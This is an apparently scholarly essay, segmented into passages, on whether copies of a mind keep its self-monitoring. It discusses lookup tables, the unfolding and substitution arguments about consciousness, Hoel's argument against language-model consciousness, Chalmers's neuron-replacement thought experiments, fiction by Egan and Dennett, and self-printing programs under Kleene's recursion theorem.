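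Julian D'Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, applies this argument to language models. Pythia-12b, a fairly small model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688. A table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. D'Costa concludes that any real device observed to behave this way must have some non-trivial internal structure. The size of the table supports that conclusion, but not the much stronger claim in the essay's title that the device must be conscious.

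Block answers the objection that his machine would be too large to build by saying that it only has to be logically possible. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings and accepted that this is more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Similarly, physical limits on size can't settle whether a perfect copy must, in principle, monitor itself.

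Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to prevent searches from growing exponentially, which would make efficiency a requirement in principle. Block answers that anyone who adds this requirement to a behavioural definition has conceded that the internal process matters. Pelczar holds that wasting resources doesn't stop something from being a mind.

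Size does matter when we ask whether a particular machine that talks like the student is monitoring itself, because it rules out a complete table, although a table for a very simple monitor in a short conversation fits on a phone. But size doesn't rule out the logging copy, which needs only one more line of paper for each verdict and still has no running count. So the arguments from size show that a real device must do some work to produce its answers, but not that it must do the work as the mistakes happen.

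### Unfolding the agent

The error-counting agent has a feedback loop, because its two relays get each new count from the one they already hold. We unfold it for 20 steps by giving each step its own pair of relays. The first input sets the first pair. Each later pair gets its count from the pair before it and the input for its own step, so no signal travels back to an earlier pair.

Suppose the inputs are "wrong", "wrong", "right" and "how sure are you?". The count in the agent's two relays goes to 1, then 2, then back to 1. In the unfolded copy, the first pair of relays goes to 1 and stays there, the second goes to 2 and the third to 1. The fourth step receives a count of 1 and answers "sure". The copy needs 40 relays instead of two, and it can't respond to a twenty-first input. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch describe the same trade-off for neural networks in *Consciousness* (2014), where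 the loop-free version generally has many more nodes and connections.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built a looped network of four units, which sometimes make random errors, and a loop-free chain. For any input, both networks give each output with the same probability after the same delay, so no number of tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

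Networks can also develop internal differences that nobody designed. He and colleagues trained 30 looped networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits had so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 were 100% accurate. In ten networks, the smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units. In nineteen it had three, and in one it had four.

The unfolded copy keeps more of the agent's process than the table does, because it calculates a new count from the previous one as each verdict arrives. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish recurrence in an algorithm from recurrence in a physical causal structure. The unfolded copy has only the algorithmic kind, since it repeats the same calculation in a different place each time. As with the unfolded network in Kanai and Ma's example, that is a problem only for someone who thinks a monitor must be a lasting part of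 the system.

This depends on feeding in the inputs one at a time. If we presented all 20 together at the end, something outside the network would have to store them until then, and nothing would compute a count until the last one arrived. The network would then be more like the logging copy.

### The unfolding and substitution arguments

According to some theories of consciousness, a system must contain loops to be conscious. Under recurrent processing theory, feedforward processing, which has no loops, is unconscious. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole, and assigns none to a network without loops. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) concluded that theories of this kind are "either false or outside the realm of science".

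The unfolding argument starts from the fact that researchers rely on reports and other behaviour to find out what someone is conscious of. An unfolded copy gives the same reports as the original, so experiments that rely on them must have the same results for both. If a theory says that only the original is conscious, it is false if the copy's reports count as evidence, and if they don't count, no experiment of this kind can show that the original's loops matter.

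Tononi and Koch, who support IIT, had already accepted that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, although behaviour is a good first guide in people and other evolved organisms. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that could each run a toll booth by counting eight coins before opening the gate. They do the same job, but the theory gives a different account of what each one is in itself. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig object in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022) that such a view makes consciousness powerless to affect anything measurable, including what people say about it. We could then no longer trust reports of experience, yet IIT bases its axioms on them. Larissa Albantakis notes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) that critics have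 challenged the argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extended the argument well beyond loops. In their model of an experiment, a theory uses data about a system's internal workings to predict which experiences it could be having, and the experimenter uses its reports to infer which experience it is having. If pred(*o*) is the set of predicted experiences for a dataset *o*, and inf(*o*) is the inferred experience, prediction and inference conflict when

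inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*).

If the system is replaced with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory makes an incompatible prediction, the inference from the reports stays the same, so it must conflict with at least one of the two predictions. If such a replacement exists for every possible report, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. The replacement can be made by unfolding a network or by using a different kind of computer. A theorist could avoid the problem by letting the reports determine the prediction, but then the prediction and the inference could never conflict, and no experiment could test the theory.

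We can try the same argument on a theory of self-monitoring. Suppose that, according to the theory, a system monitors its errors only if one of its parts keeps a running count. The agent and the logging copy always give the same answers, but by this theory only the agent monitors itself. If the answers were our only data, we would face Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma. They say that theories of temperature escape it because we can collect the relevant data in two independent ways, from a thermometer and from the motion of particles. Claims about error-counting also escape it, since we can open the casing and look for the count.

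Functionalists have a different reply. Doerig and colleagues exempted theories that tie consciousness to a function, whatever causal structure carries it out. One example is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a system makes it available to many of its parts at once. They gave a loop-free toy model of this workspace. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends the exemption against Kleiner and Hoel. He considers two versions of the toll-booth counter, one with feedback and one without, each with eight states labelled with three binary digits. The state labelled 100 in one version has the same relations to inputs, outputs and other states as the state labelled 111 in the other. A functionalist who looks only at these relations will make the same prediction for both versions, so replacing one with the other doesn't count against functionalism.

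Ganesh points out that a single output doesn't reveal an agent's functional state, which matters because nobody could test a functionalist's predictions if behaviour determined them. When the error-counting agent says "sure", its count could be 0 or 1. Experiments could also refute a functionalist theory that linked states to the wrong experiences. If a theory said that a count of 1 was a state of doubt, an agent with that count saying "sure" would be evidence against it. But the answers an agent would give in every possible future conversation do fix its functional state, so a functionalist of Ganesh's kind must say the same about every perfect copy, including the lookup table. Pelczar would readily attribute the same beliefs to the table, but Yudkowsky could not recall anyone, functionalist or not, who had claimed that such a table would be conscious.

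### Language models

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) combines the two constructions. A typical language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it computes a fixed function from a text to the probabilities of the next token. In principle, a network with one very wide layer between input and output could approximate this function as closely as we like, and a table could reproduce that network's outputs.

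Hoel argues that a theory could count the lookup table as conscious only on the basis of its outputs, which would make the theory untestable. A testable theory on which the language model is conscious must therefore rely on a property the table lacks, such as the model's many layers. But one can change that property without changing the outputs, so the substitution argument applies and the theory is false. Assuming that a true, testable theory of consciousness exists, Hoel concludes that the model is not conscious. He gives a parallel argument against theories based on algorithms, in which the replacement is the shortest program that computes the same function.

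Hoel thinks people may escape the argument because they keep learning. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, leaving aside randomness and internal changes not caused by inputs. A static table can imitate a learner only if it receives the learner's history along with each new input. Hoel says a language model works this way in conversation, since it receives all the earlier messages again with each new one.

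By this definition, the error-counting agent isn't static either. When asked how sure it is, it may say "sure" now and "unsure" after two verdicts of "wrong". Two relays are enough to pass the test, so the test seems to detect memory in general, not learning. Hoel regards continual learning as only a necessary condition for consciousness, so he doesn't have to call the agent conscious. But the result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A language model is static if the transcript of a conversation is an input, but if the transcript is part of the system, the same question can get different answers, as it can from the logging copy and its list. On Hoel's description, a language model resembles the logging copy. Its record of its own mistakes from one message to the next is in the transcript, and it has to work out from there how well it has been doing.

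D'Costa's calculation was an objection to this argument, because nobody can build the table and so there are no reports from it to compare with the model's. Hoel replied that a machine can refute a theory even if it is too big to build, and that the table is only the last in a chain of substitutes. His first point resembles Block's reply and seems right when the claim is about what a theory implies.

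The blogger jackmastermind, in *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, rejects the assumption that consciousness must have a testable theory in Hoel's sense. Computation has no such theory either, but nobody infers that language models don't compute. The essay also imagines medieval scientists who call anything that looks like water "water". When someone makes pure ethanol, which looks the same, the scientists declare that they have refuted the theory that water contains oxygen and hydrogen. They mistook a rough sign of water for its definition. Anyone who defined self-monitoring by its usual outward signs would make the same mistake about the lookup table.

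Another problem is that Hoel uses the table's outputs as evidence against a theory that says the table is not conscious, even though he agrees that it is not. By his own account, then, the theory is right about the table and the outputs are misleading. He could fairly reply that the language model's identical outputs are equally worthless as evidence that it is conscious, but that would not prove that the model lacks consciousness.

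### From a table to a counter

We can turn Pelczar's workbook into an unfolded copy, and then into the agent itself, without changing its answers. For 20 inputs, the workbook starts with one sheet for every history of up to 19 inputs, or about 1.7 billion. Many of these sheets are equivalent, such as those for "wrong", "wrong", "right" and for "right", "right", "wrong", which both have a count of 1. Merging all the sheets that have the same count at the same step leaves only 74.

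The smaller workbook is the unfolded copy in another form, since the sheet open at each step corresponds to the setting of that step's relays. If the computer can also return to sheets it has already used, four sheets are enough for any number of steps, and the workbook is now the agent's machine table.

At every stage, the open sheet corresponds to a particular count, but the sheets cover very different numbers of histories. In the largest workbook, hundreds of millions of sheets correspond to a count of 2, and nothing marks them as alike. A misprinted answer on one of them affects only one question after one history. In the workbook with four sheets, a misprinted answer on the sheet for 2 affects every conversation in which someone asks that question while the count is 2.

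This is a good reason to say that the largest workbook doesn't follow the agent's process, even though it carries the same information. Whoever filled in the sheets applied the rule for counting errors, and the computer only finds the results. The four-sheet workbook also uses lookup, but its lookups are the same procedure as counting errors, so lookup itself can't be what is wrong with Block's machine. Block said that the machine lacked a certain richness, which might have to do with applying abstract principles, and the largest workbook has no rule that covers more than one history. The unfolded copy has such a rule, but with a separate version for each of the 20 steps, so an engineer would have to make the same change 20 times to alter how it counts errors.

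## Replacing or imitating a brain

The workbooks and the unfolded copy keep the error-counting agent's answers but rearrange its parts. An engineer could instead keep the arrangement and change the material. She replaces one of the agent's two relays with a wooden lever that does the same job, and later replaces the other in the same way. The device has a running count at every stage. A second engineer imitates the agent without opening it. She connects an adjustable device to the same inputs, compares its answers with the agent's, and adjusts it after every mismatch until the mismatches stop. Her device might end up with a running count, a list of verdicts or something else.

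Philosophers and fiction writers have imagined both methods applied to brains.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument about gradual replacement is about experience, but it relies on a claim about self-monitoring. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends a principle of organisational invariance for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. The principle states that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences, provided the two match in enough detail to fix how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks that matching a brain neuron by neuron is probably sufficient.

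To defend the principle, he supposes that it is false and that Robot, his isomorph made of silicon chips, has no experience at all. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Between Chalmers and Robot there is a series of possible systems, each with one more chip in place of a neuron.
2. Each chip does its neuron's job, so all the systems are functional isomorphs and behave alike.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away.
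4. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because a single neuron would then make the difference between rich experience and none, and the known laws of nature contain no such jumps.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle has faint experiences but judges them to be vivid.
6. A conscious, rational being whose mind is working properly is not so thoroughly wrong about its own experience.
7. Therefore, experience neither vanishes nor fades, and Robot is conscious.

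Chalmers calls the system in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Chalmers would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and perhaps have a throbbing headache. Joe describes all this in the same words, but he sees pale pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. He also claims to see many shades of red, although several of them look the same to him. Chalmers accepts that such a being is logically possible but argues that it is very unlikely in our world. Joe's judgements don't change as his experience fades, whereas ours do when we fall asleep.

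Self-monitoring enters the argument at the fifth premise. Suppose the student is halfway through her replacement and makes a slip in her arithmetic. In her original brain, some neurons register the slip and send signals to others that make her hesitate. A chip that receives and sends the same signals can replace any of these neurons without disturbing the rest. When only chips remain, some of them still register the slip as it happens and others still respond. This follows from the definition of a functional isomorph, so Chalmers doesn't have to argue for it. He therefore assumes that self-monitoring survives and concludes that experience does too, and a critic can accept the assumption but reject the conclusion.

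The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome. As chips replace more of the patient's neurons, she goes blind and wants to cry out that she can't see, but she hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. She would then be monitoring herself accurately but unable to act on what she noticed. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in her head for these new thoughts to occur. Her remaining neurons do what they did when she could see, and each chip does what its neuron did. Panic and disbelief would require a change in some process, and there has been none. The point is even clearer for the error-counting agent, because if one relay and one lever together store a count of 2, there is no third part to hold a secret count of 0.

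### Whether Joe could be so wrong

Some critics reject the sixth premise. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says they are not counterexamples because their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block replies that something is clearly wrong with Joe, since Joe's introspection keeps giving the wrong result. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by assuming that functional isomorphs are always equally healthy, which nobody who thinks the material matters will grant.

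Eric Schwitzgebel argues that ordinary people may already be as mistaken as Joe. Some say their experience at any moment is full of detail, including the feel of the shoes on their feet. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. If their experiences are not very different, at least one group must be badly wrong.

He also objects that the thought experiment guarantees Joe's judgements in advance. Suppose a process at the front of the brain uses signals from the back to judge our visual experience. If a change of material at the back alters the experience but not the signals, the judgement has to stay the same, so the unchanged judgement is no evidence about the experience. A brain in a vat that receives all its usual signals likewise cannot notice that it has no body.

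Chalmers can answer that he relies on a general regularity, that rational people judge their experiences fairly well, and never treated the sameness of the judgements as evidence. But we know of this regularity only from cases in which the brain works differently when experience changes, so that there is something for the person to detect. Joe's case lacks this condition, so extending the regularity to him is risky. The objection doesn't affect the claim about self-monitoring, because stipulating that each chip does its neuron's job is enough to establish that the chips preserve the process that leads to a judgement.

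Mogensen accepts the sixth premise and looks for a gap earlier in the argument. He considers the view that each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no sharp limit to what counts as a brain. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a faint one. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what the experience is like.

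Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some stage, it is unclear whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anybody else. Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover, in which case experience would have to stop at a definite neuron. Mogensen offers them a second comparison, in which someone writes a sentence about a man's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left.

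This reply commits Mogensen to the controversial view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of the whole pattern. Otherwise, if the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, we might expect Joe to lose only his visual experience and go on insisting that he can see, which is the kind of mistake the sixth premise rules out. Chalmers himself accepts a similar view of experience. Some opponents think that local activity in visual areas is enough for visual experience, but they have their own reason to doubt the sixth premise, because a person may be unable to report such activity.

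The statue also helps to separate experience from self-monitoring. If its bronze is gradually replaced with gold, it eventually stops being "a bronze of Aristotle" but remains "a statue of Aristotle" throughout. If self-monitoring means tracking one's own states and using the result, then, like being a statue, it doesn't depend on a particular material. Someone can hold that experience requires living tissue, as a bronze requires bronze, and still agree that the student with half her neurons replaced catches her mistakes as well as before.

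### Switching between two circuits

The argument about Joe does not show that Robot's experiences are the same as Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the systems between them might see intermediate colours. They could all be right about how vivid their experiences were and how many shades they saw.

Chalmers designed a second argument to exclude this. He divides the replacement into steps of a tenth of the brain. Since ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, there must be two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ noticeably. Suppose Chalmers is one of them, and the other, Bill, has silicon in place of a tenth of Chalmers's neurons. Surgeons install a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head, beside the neurons that do the same job, and add a switch that selects which of the two is active. When someone flips the switch, Chalmers becomes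 almost exactly like Bill, so the apple in front of him should turn from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly should make the apple alternate between the two colours. But he won't notice anything, because his functional organisation is the same as if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change, and he concludes that the colours never differed.

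He admits that the argument has gaps. It can't rule out a difference as small as the one between two similar shades of red. If a step replaced half the brain, one might say that the switch created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Also, a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the original can't simply take over from it.

Chalmers sees no point in carrying out the experiment, because we already know that he would report a constant red. He adds that the experiment would leave him more convinced than before, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. Schwitzgebel's objection is strongest here, because if Chalmers is certain to give the same report whether or not the colours dance, the report can't help us decide whether they do. Chalmers also has a better argument. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job.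 If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own colours might be dancing now. This makes his opponents' view harder to accept, although it doesn't show that the view is false.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) say in *Let's Dance!* that the argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They agree that it would be absurd for someone to experience dancing colours without noticing, but they deny that anyone in the story does. They call the person with the original circuit CarboBob and the person with the silicon circuit SiliBob. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, but it doesn't follow that either experiences a shift from one colour to the other. The shift seems obvious only if we imagine an inner viewer elsewhere in the brain who watches the colours each circuit sends.

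They go on to argue that SiliBob could not notice a shift, because he would have to remember that the apple used to look red. Remembering a colour involves some of the same visual machinery as seeing it, and in SiliBob that machinery is silicon, so he both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue. To notice a change, a system must compare its present state with some record of an earlier one. The switch has altered both, so SiliBob's self-monitoring finds no difference even though it is working perfectly.

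This explanation could also account for part of Joe's predicament. If his memories have faded along with his experiences, he may be right that the uniforms look as bright as they ever did. But he also claims to see several shades of red side by side where he experiences only one, and that mistake doesn't involve memory. Chalmers originally thought the argument about dancing colours was stronger than the one about fading, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the latter.

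### Whether a chip can do a neuron's job

All of this assumes that a chip can replace a neuron, which the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts. In a passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, she says that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", and that this would go well beyond Chalmers's electronic substitutes.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* explains the difference between a simulation and a duplicate with a model of a forest fire, in which burning trees ignite their neighbours. A laptop can simulate the fire by charging and discharging tiny components that stand for trees. Students can simulate it by lighting candles on a chessboard according to the model's rules. But if they place matches close enough for one to light the next, they have duplicated the fire in the respects the model covers, because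 the matches really burn and the fire spreads by the process the model describes.

The essay then lists what a duplicate of a brain would need, using a published model with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Some requirements are electrical, such as parts that have the right voltages and fire in spikes. Others are chemical, such as moving ions that drive the activity, and dopamine and enzymes that act on the synapses. The synapses must also change over short and long periods, and everything must have the right connections. A computer that solves the model's equations is only a simulation. Engineers have met some of the requirements separately. In 1991, Mahowald and Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. In 2020, Keene and colleagues joined an electronic device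 to living cells that release dopamine, forming a hybrid synapse that changed in response to the dopamine.

Whether a chip does a neuron's job depends on how much we include in the job. *Everything and More* raises the same problem for whole brain emulation, which means running a software model of someone's brain. Emulation seems feasible, though extremely difficult, if it requires only a diagram of the connections between neurons. The prospects are much less clear if the chemistry matters too. Copying every molecule would be out of reach in the near future, even by 2064, the date by which one researcher gave emulation a 50% chance.

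Chalmers has a short answer to Chirimuuta. If silicon can't do what neurons do, there are no silicon isomorphs, and a principle about isomorphs remains true. He repeats the condition in a later essay, *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), where he says that a computer can be an isomorph of a brain only if the behaviour of the brain's components is computable. This answer protects the principle, but the principle may then apply only to other brains.

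The claim about self-monitoring still holds in the same way. A copy with exact replacements for all the parts keeps the original's self-monitoring, even if only neurons can serve as replacements. The objection is a bigger problem for approximate copies. Suppose the student's hesitation after a slip depends partly on dopamine, and her chips reproduce the spikes but ignore the dopamine. She might register her slips but not slow down after them.

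A device that imitates the whole brain avoids this difficulty, since it needs to match only what enters and leaves the head. But the brain also exchanges chemicals with the blood. In Greg Egan's story about such a device, surgeons fill the empty skull with a spongy object that takes up as much oxygen and glucose as a brain and does some of the brain's chemical work. The device itself detects chemical signals in the blood, but it controls the body only through nerve signals.

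### A device that learns to be someone

*Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995), a story first published in 1990, describes a society in which nearly everyone has a small computer, the jewel, inside their skull from childhood. The jewel receives the same signals from the senses and the blood as the brain does, but it controls nothing. Another device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and slightly rebuilds the jewel whenever they differ. Most people have an operation in their early thirties to put the jewel in charge of the body and turn off the teacher. For a week, a computer compares the jewel's outgoing nerve signals with the brain's. Surgeons then remove the brain.

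The teacher checks more than behaviour, but it samples only certain critical neurons. If the student had a jewel and her doubt about a sum showed up in one of those neurons, the jewel would need a matching state at the same moment. It could still reach that state in a different way. The narrator learns at university that a flexible enough network can copy almost any system's outputs without showing how the system works. The test after the operation is weaker still, since it covers only outgoing signals and lasts only a week.

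Training also covers only what has happened so far. Like the logging copy with a short sheet of paper, a jewel could pass every comparison to date and still fail on something new. The brain in the story has always controlled its body. It may have a process that would raise an alarm if its hand moved against its intentions, but nothing has ever triggered that alarm. A jewel without the process could have matched the brain's behaviour for decades, and the teacher would have caught the omission only if it sampled the right neurons.

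One Sunday, the narrator decides to order apples but watches his hand order pineapples. He assumes that his jewel has taken over, then realises that this is impossible and that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, and his wishes had matched the body's movements only because the teacher kept correcting him.

This jewel evidently compares what it intends with what the body does, much as Wu and Xiao's agents compare a message with its echo. But we know that only because Egan tells the story from the jewel's point of view. The training didn't ensure it. Another jewel might have diverged from the brain without noticing, and since neither jewel controlled the body, nobody watching the body could have told the two apart.

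The jewel's thoughts about itself had also been false for years. When the brain correctly thought "I moved my hand", the jewel had the same thought at the same moment, but it had never moved anything. So even a perfect copy of the brain's monitoring process would have given a false result in the jewel.

With the operation a week away, the jewel tries to match the brain again by guessing what it will do. The jewel worries that its fear of discovery, which the brain does not share, and its efforts to hide that fear will distort its responses. In this case, monitoring makes the match worse, because the jewel's knowledge that it differs from the brain is a further difference.

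The jewel survives, and later guesses why the hospital's test lasts only a week. Neurons die and the jewel's parts don't, so without the teacher a small difference in timing must eventually appear, after which the jewel and the brain diverge irreversibly. The jewel was therefore never a perfect copy, even before the teacher failed. A perfect copy of a brain would have to decline as the brain does, just as the student's copy has to tire when she would.

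### A computer running in step with a brain

*Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978) describes a computer copy of a brain. Its builders tried to reproduce the brain's internal structure but could test the copy only by its outputs. Before the narrator goes on a dangerous mission, surgeons move his brain, Yorick, to a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio. Technicians also write a program, Hubert, intended to reproduce all of Yorick's information processing at the same speed. Yorick and Hubert both receive the body's signals, and a switch determines which one controls the body. Their outputs are identical for weeks, and the narrator can flip the switch while speaking and finish his sentence without a pause.

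He says the matching outputs were encouraging but "did not prove" that the technicians had copied the brain's functional structure. He is right, since a switch between the error-counting agent and its logging copy would also go unnoticed. Hubert must have some record of how the sentence began, but we can't tell from the smooth ending whether Hubert checks its words as Yorick does.

Eventually Hubert and Yorick diverge. Dennett doesn't say why, but the story contains a possible cause. When the narrator's wrist hurts badly, he asks Houston to put codeine straight into the vat. That would affect Yorick and not Hubert, unless somebody adjusted the program to match. Once the two differ slightly, they respond slightly differently to the next input, and the difference grows. The one not controlling the body hears its own voice saying things it didn't mean to say. Two weeks later, the narrator flips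 the switch during a lecture, and the other system shouts with relief and explains what has happened, though it doesn't know whether it is Hubert or Yorick.

This is much like what Searle imagined happening to his patient, but Chalmers's reply doesn't apply here because two complete systems are connected to one body, and the unspoken thoughts can occur in one of them.

But drift need not grow. Suppose the agent and the logging copy have both received one "wrong", and a second "wrong" reaches only the agent. The agent's count is now 2, while the copy's list gives 1, so they would answer the question differently. If both then received two verdicts of "right", both counts would be 0, and if both received two of "wrong", both would be 3. In either case they would agree again, although the copy's list would always be one entry short. A brain and its copy would be less likely to come back into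 agreement, because so much of what happens to a brain leaves a lasting trace.

The outburst at the lecture doesn't prove that the hidden system had been monitoring itself. If Yorick would react this way after two weeks without control, every perfect copy of Yorick must too, including a lookup table with an entry for those two weeks. The outburst does show that the hidden system wasn't repeating what the other system said, since the other system knew nothing about the drift. It is also evidence against a device that had merely learned to imitate Yorick's ordinary days, which would have had no example to follow.

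### The size of the part

Copying a mind part by part therefore preserves its self-monitoring by construction, whereas a copy that only imitates the mind's overall behaviour may or may not have anything inside it that monitors itself. This contrast depends on the size of the parts. In the gradual uploading that Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it and then replaces it. Each device imitates its neuron much as the jewel imitates the brain, so what goes on inside the neuron may be lost. This hardly matters if the student's error-checking depends on many neurons acting together, because the relations between them remain.

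Chalmers also mentions replacing entire brain areas at once. If one area alone detected the student's slips, engineers who matched only its input and output signals could replace it with a lookup table. Replacing the whole brain this way would be the same as imitating it.

The agent that stores its count three times shows how fine the division into parts has to be. An engineer who replaces each of the three counters, and the mechanism that compares them, will preserve the agent's ability to correct its memory. If she treats the whole memory as one part and matches what it does in normal use, she may put in a single counter, and the agent will lose that ability. Chalmers's standard would allow this, since one counter is enough to determine how the agent is disposed to answer. A copy is certain to preserve self-monitoring only if it has separate parts for whatever does the monitoring and whatever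 is monitored.

Builders who have only outside evidence can narrow the possibilities using what they know about the original. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent AI might rebuild a dead person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. He thinks even limited records could reveal a great deal, because human brains share so much structure. If the builders of the student's copy considered only designs that resembled a human brain, they would rule out a lookup table or a list of verdicts. If their copy then hesitated and corrected itself whenever she would have, it would very probably be catching its slips as she did. That inference would depend on the restriction on the copy's design as much as on the match in behaviour.

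## When a copy examines its own implementation

The builders of the student's copy know that it runs on chips, but the copy may not. It could find out by looking at a hospital scan of itself or, if its builders allowed this, by reading its own program. The scan is an outer route to self-knowledge, because the information arrives through the eyes. Reading the program is an inner route, because the answer depends on the implementation even though nothing new comes in from outside. A perfect copy can take the outer route and still match the original, but if it takes the inner route, it may have to be wrong about itself to keep matching.

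### Looking at a scan

The student looks at her scan, sees neurons and says that everything looks normal, while her copy sees rows of chips in its own scan and says that there must be some mistake. Anyone listening could now tell them apart, but their answers differ only because they have seen different things, as the agent and its logging copy did when each opened its own casing. They are still behaviourally equivalent, because if someone had swapped the scans, each would have given the other's answer.

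The copy must also be exactly as hard to convince as she would be. Suppose she would dismiss the first picture of chips as a prank, demand a second scan on another machine and believe the result after a third. The copy must do the same, although only the copy would be right, because her scans would be fake. If nothing would ever persuade her, the copy can never admit that it is made of chips. If the copy had some inner hint that its scans were genuine, the hint could not affect what it said, or it would respond to real scans differently from the way she responds to fake ones.

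A test that puts the student and her copy in identical rooms, each with a scanner, is unreliable. When they scan themselves, she sees a brain and the copy sees chips, so their histories diverge and they might then behave differently for that reason alone. A fair test has to show them the same pictures. If the scanner showed live activity, she would have to watch the copy's chips at the same time as the copy did.

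### Programs that print themselves

The inner route is easiest to see in a program that prints its own text and nothing else, which programmers call a quine. An instruction in English can do the same:

> Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Print the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Let P be a program that prints its own full text, and let Q be a different program that contains the text of P and prints it once. Neither takes any input, and both always print the text of P, so they are behaviourally equivalent. But if we read the output as a description of the program that produced it, the description is true when P prints it and false when Q does.

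A third program could print its own text accurately, but its output would no longer match P's. No design can avoid this, because if a copy prints text that is both the original's and its own, the two programs have the same text. So when asked for its text, a copy with a different program can't both match the original's answer and describe itself accurately.

Suppose the error-counting agent could recognise photographs and answer a question about its own program. The table compares its answers with those of two devices that keep a list of verdicts.

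| Question | Agent | Exact copy with a list | Truthful device with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this photograph of a counter show? | a counter | a counter | a counter |
| What does this photograph of a list show? | a list | a list | a list |
| How does your own program keep track? | with a counter | with a counter | with a list |

A system can describe itself accurately without examining itself. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes a self-printing Python program that never opens its own source file. Like P, it fills a gap in a stored template with the template itself. If a programmer adds a comment, which the computer ignores, the program still prints the old text without it, and so becomes a Q. A program that printed the contents of its own file would include the comment. The self-printing program was accurate only because its author had made the template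 match the code.

If "I say 'unsure' after two verdicts of 'wrong'" is true of the agent, it is true of every exact copy, because it describes behaviour. "My program is forty lines long" describes the implementation and may be false of a copy. A program's text is a much better guide to its implementation than to its behaviour. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general method can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The agent is simple enough that its behaviour can be worked out from its program. But a complicated copy that read its own program might easily count the lines and still be unable to work out whether it behaved exactly like the original.

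### Kleene's recursion theorem

Self-printing programs may look like a trick that happens to work in some languages. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that guarantees them in every general-purpose programming language. Give each program a number, and write φₑ for whatever program number *e* computes. Let *f* be any computable rule that turns every program number into a program number. Then there is a program *e* such that

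φₑ = φ_f(e).

In other words, some program behaves exactly as the program that *f* makes out of it. The proof in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* takes only a few steps:

1. For any number *x*, write a program that takes an input *z* and starts by running program *x* on the number *x*. If that run ends with a result *v*, it then runs program *v* on *z*. Call the number of this new program *q*(*x*). We can compute it from *x* without running anything.
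2. Let *b* be a program that takes *x* and returns *f*(*q*(*x*)).
3. Let *e* be *q*(*b*). By the first step, program *e* starts by running *b* on *b*, which gives *f*(*q*(*b*)), or *f*(*e*).
4. Program *e* then runs program *f*(*e*) on its input, so the two always give the same result.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gets a self-printing program by choosing an *f* that turns each program into another that prints the first one's text. Then *e* behaves like *f*(*e*), which prints the text of *e*, so *e* prints itself. *f*(*e*) is a different program, because it contains the text of *e* plus an instruction to print it. Its output is therefore false as a report of its own text, and it is related to *e* as Q is to P.

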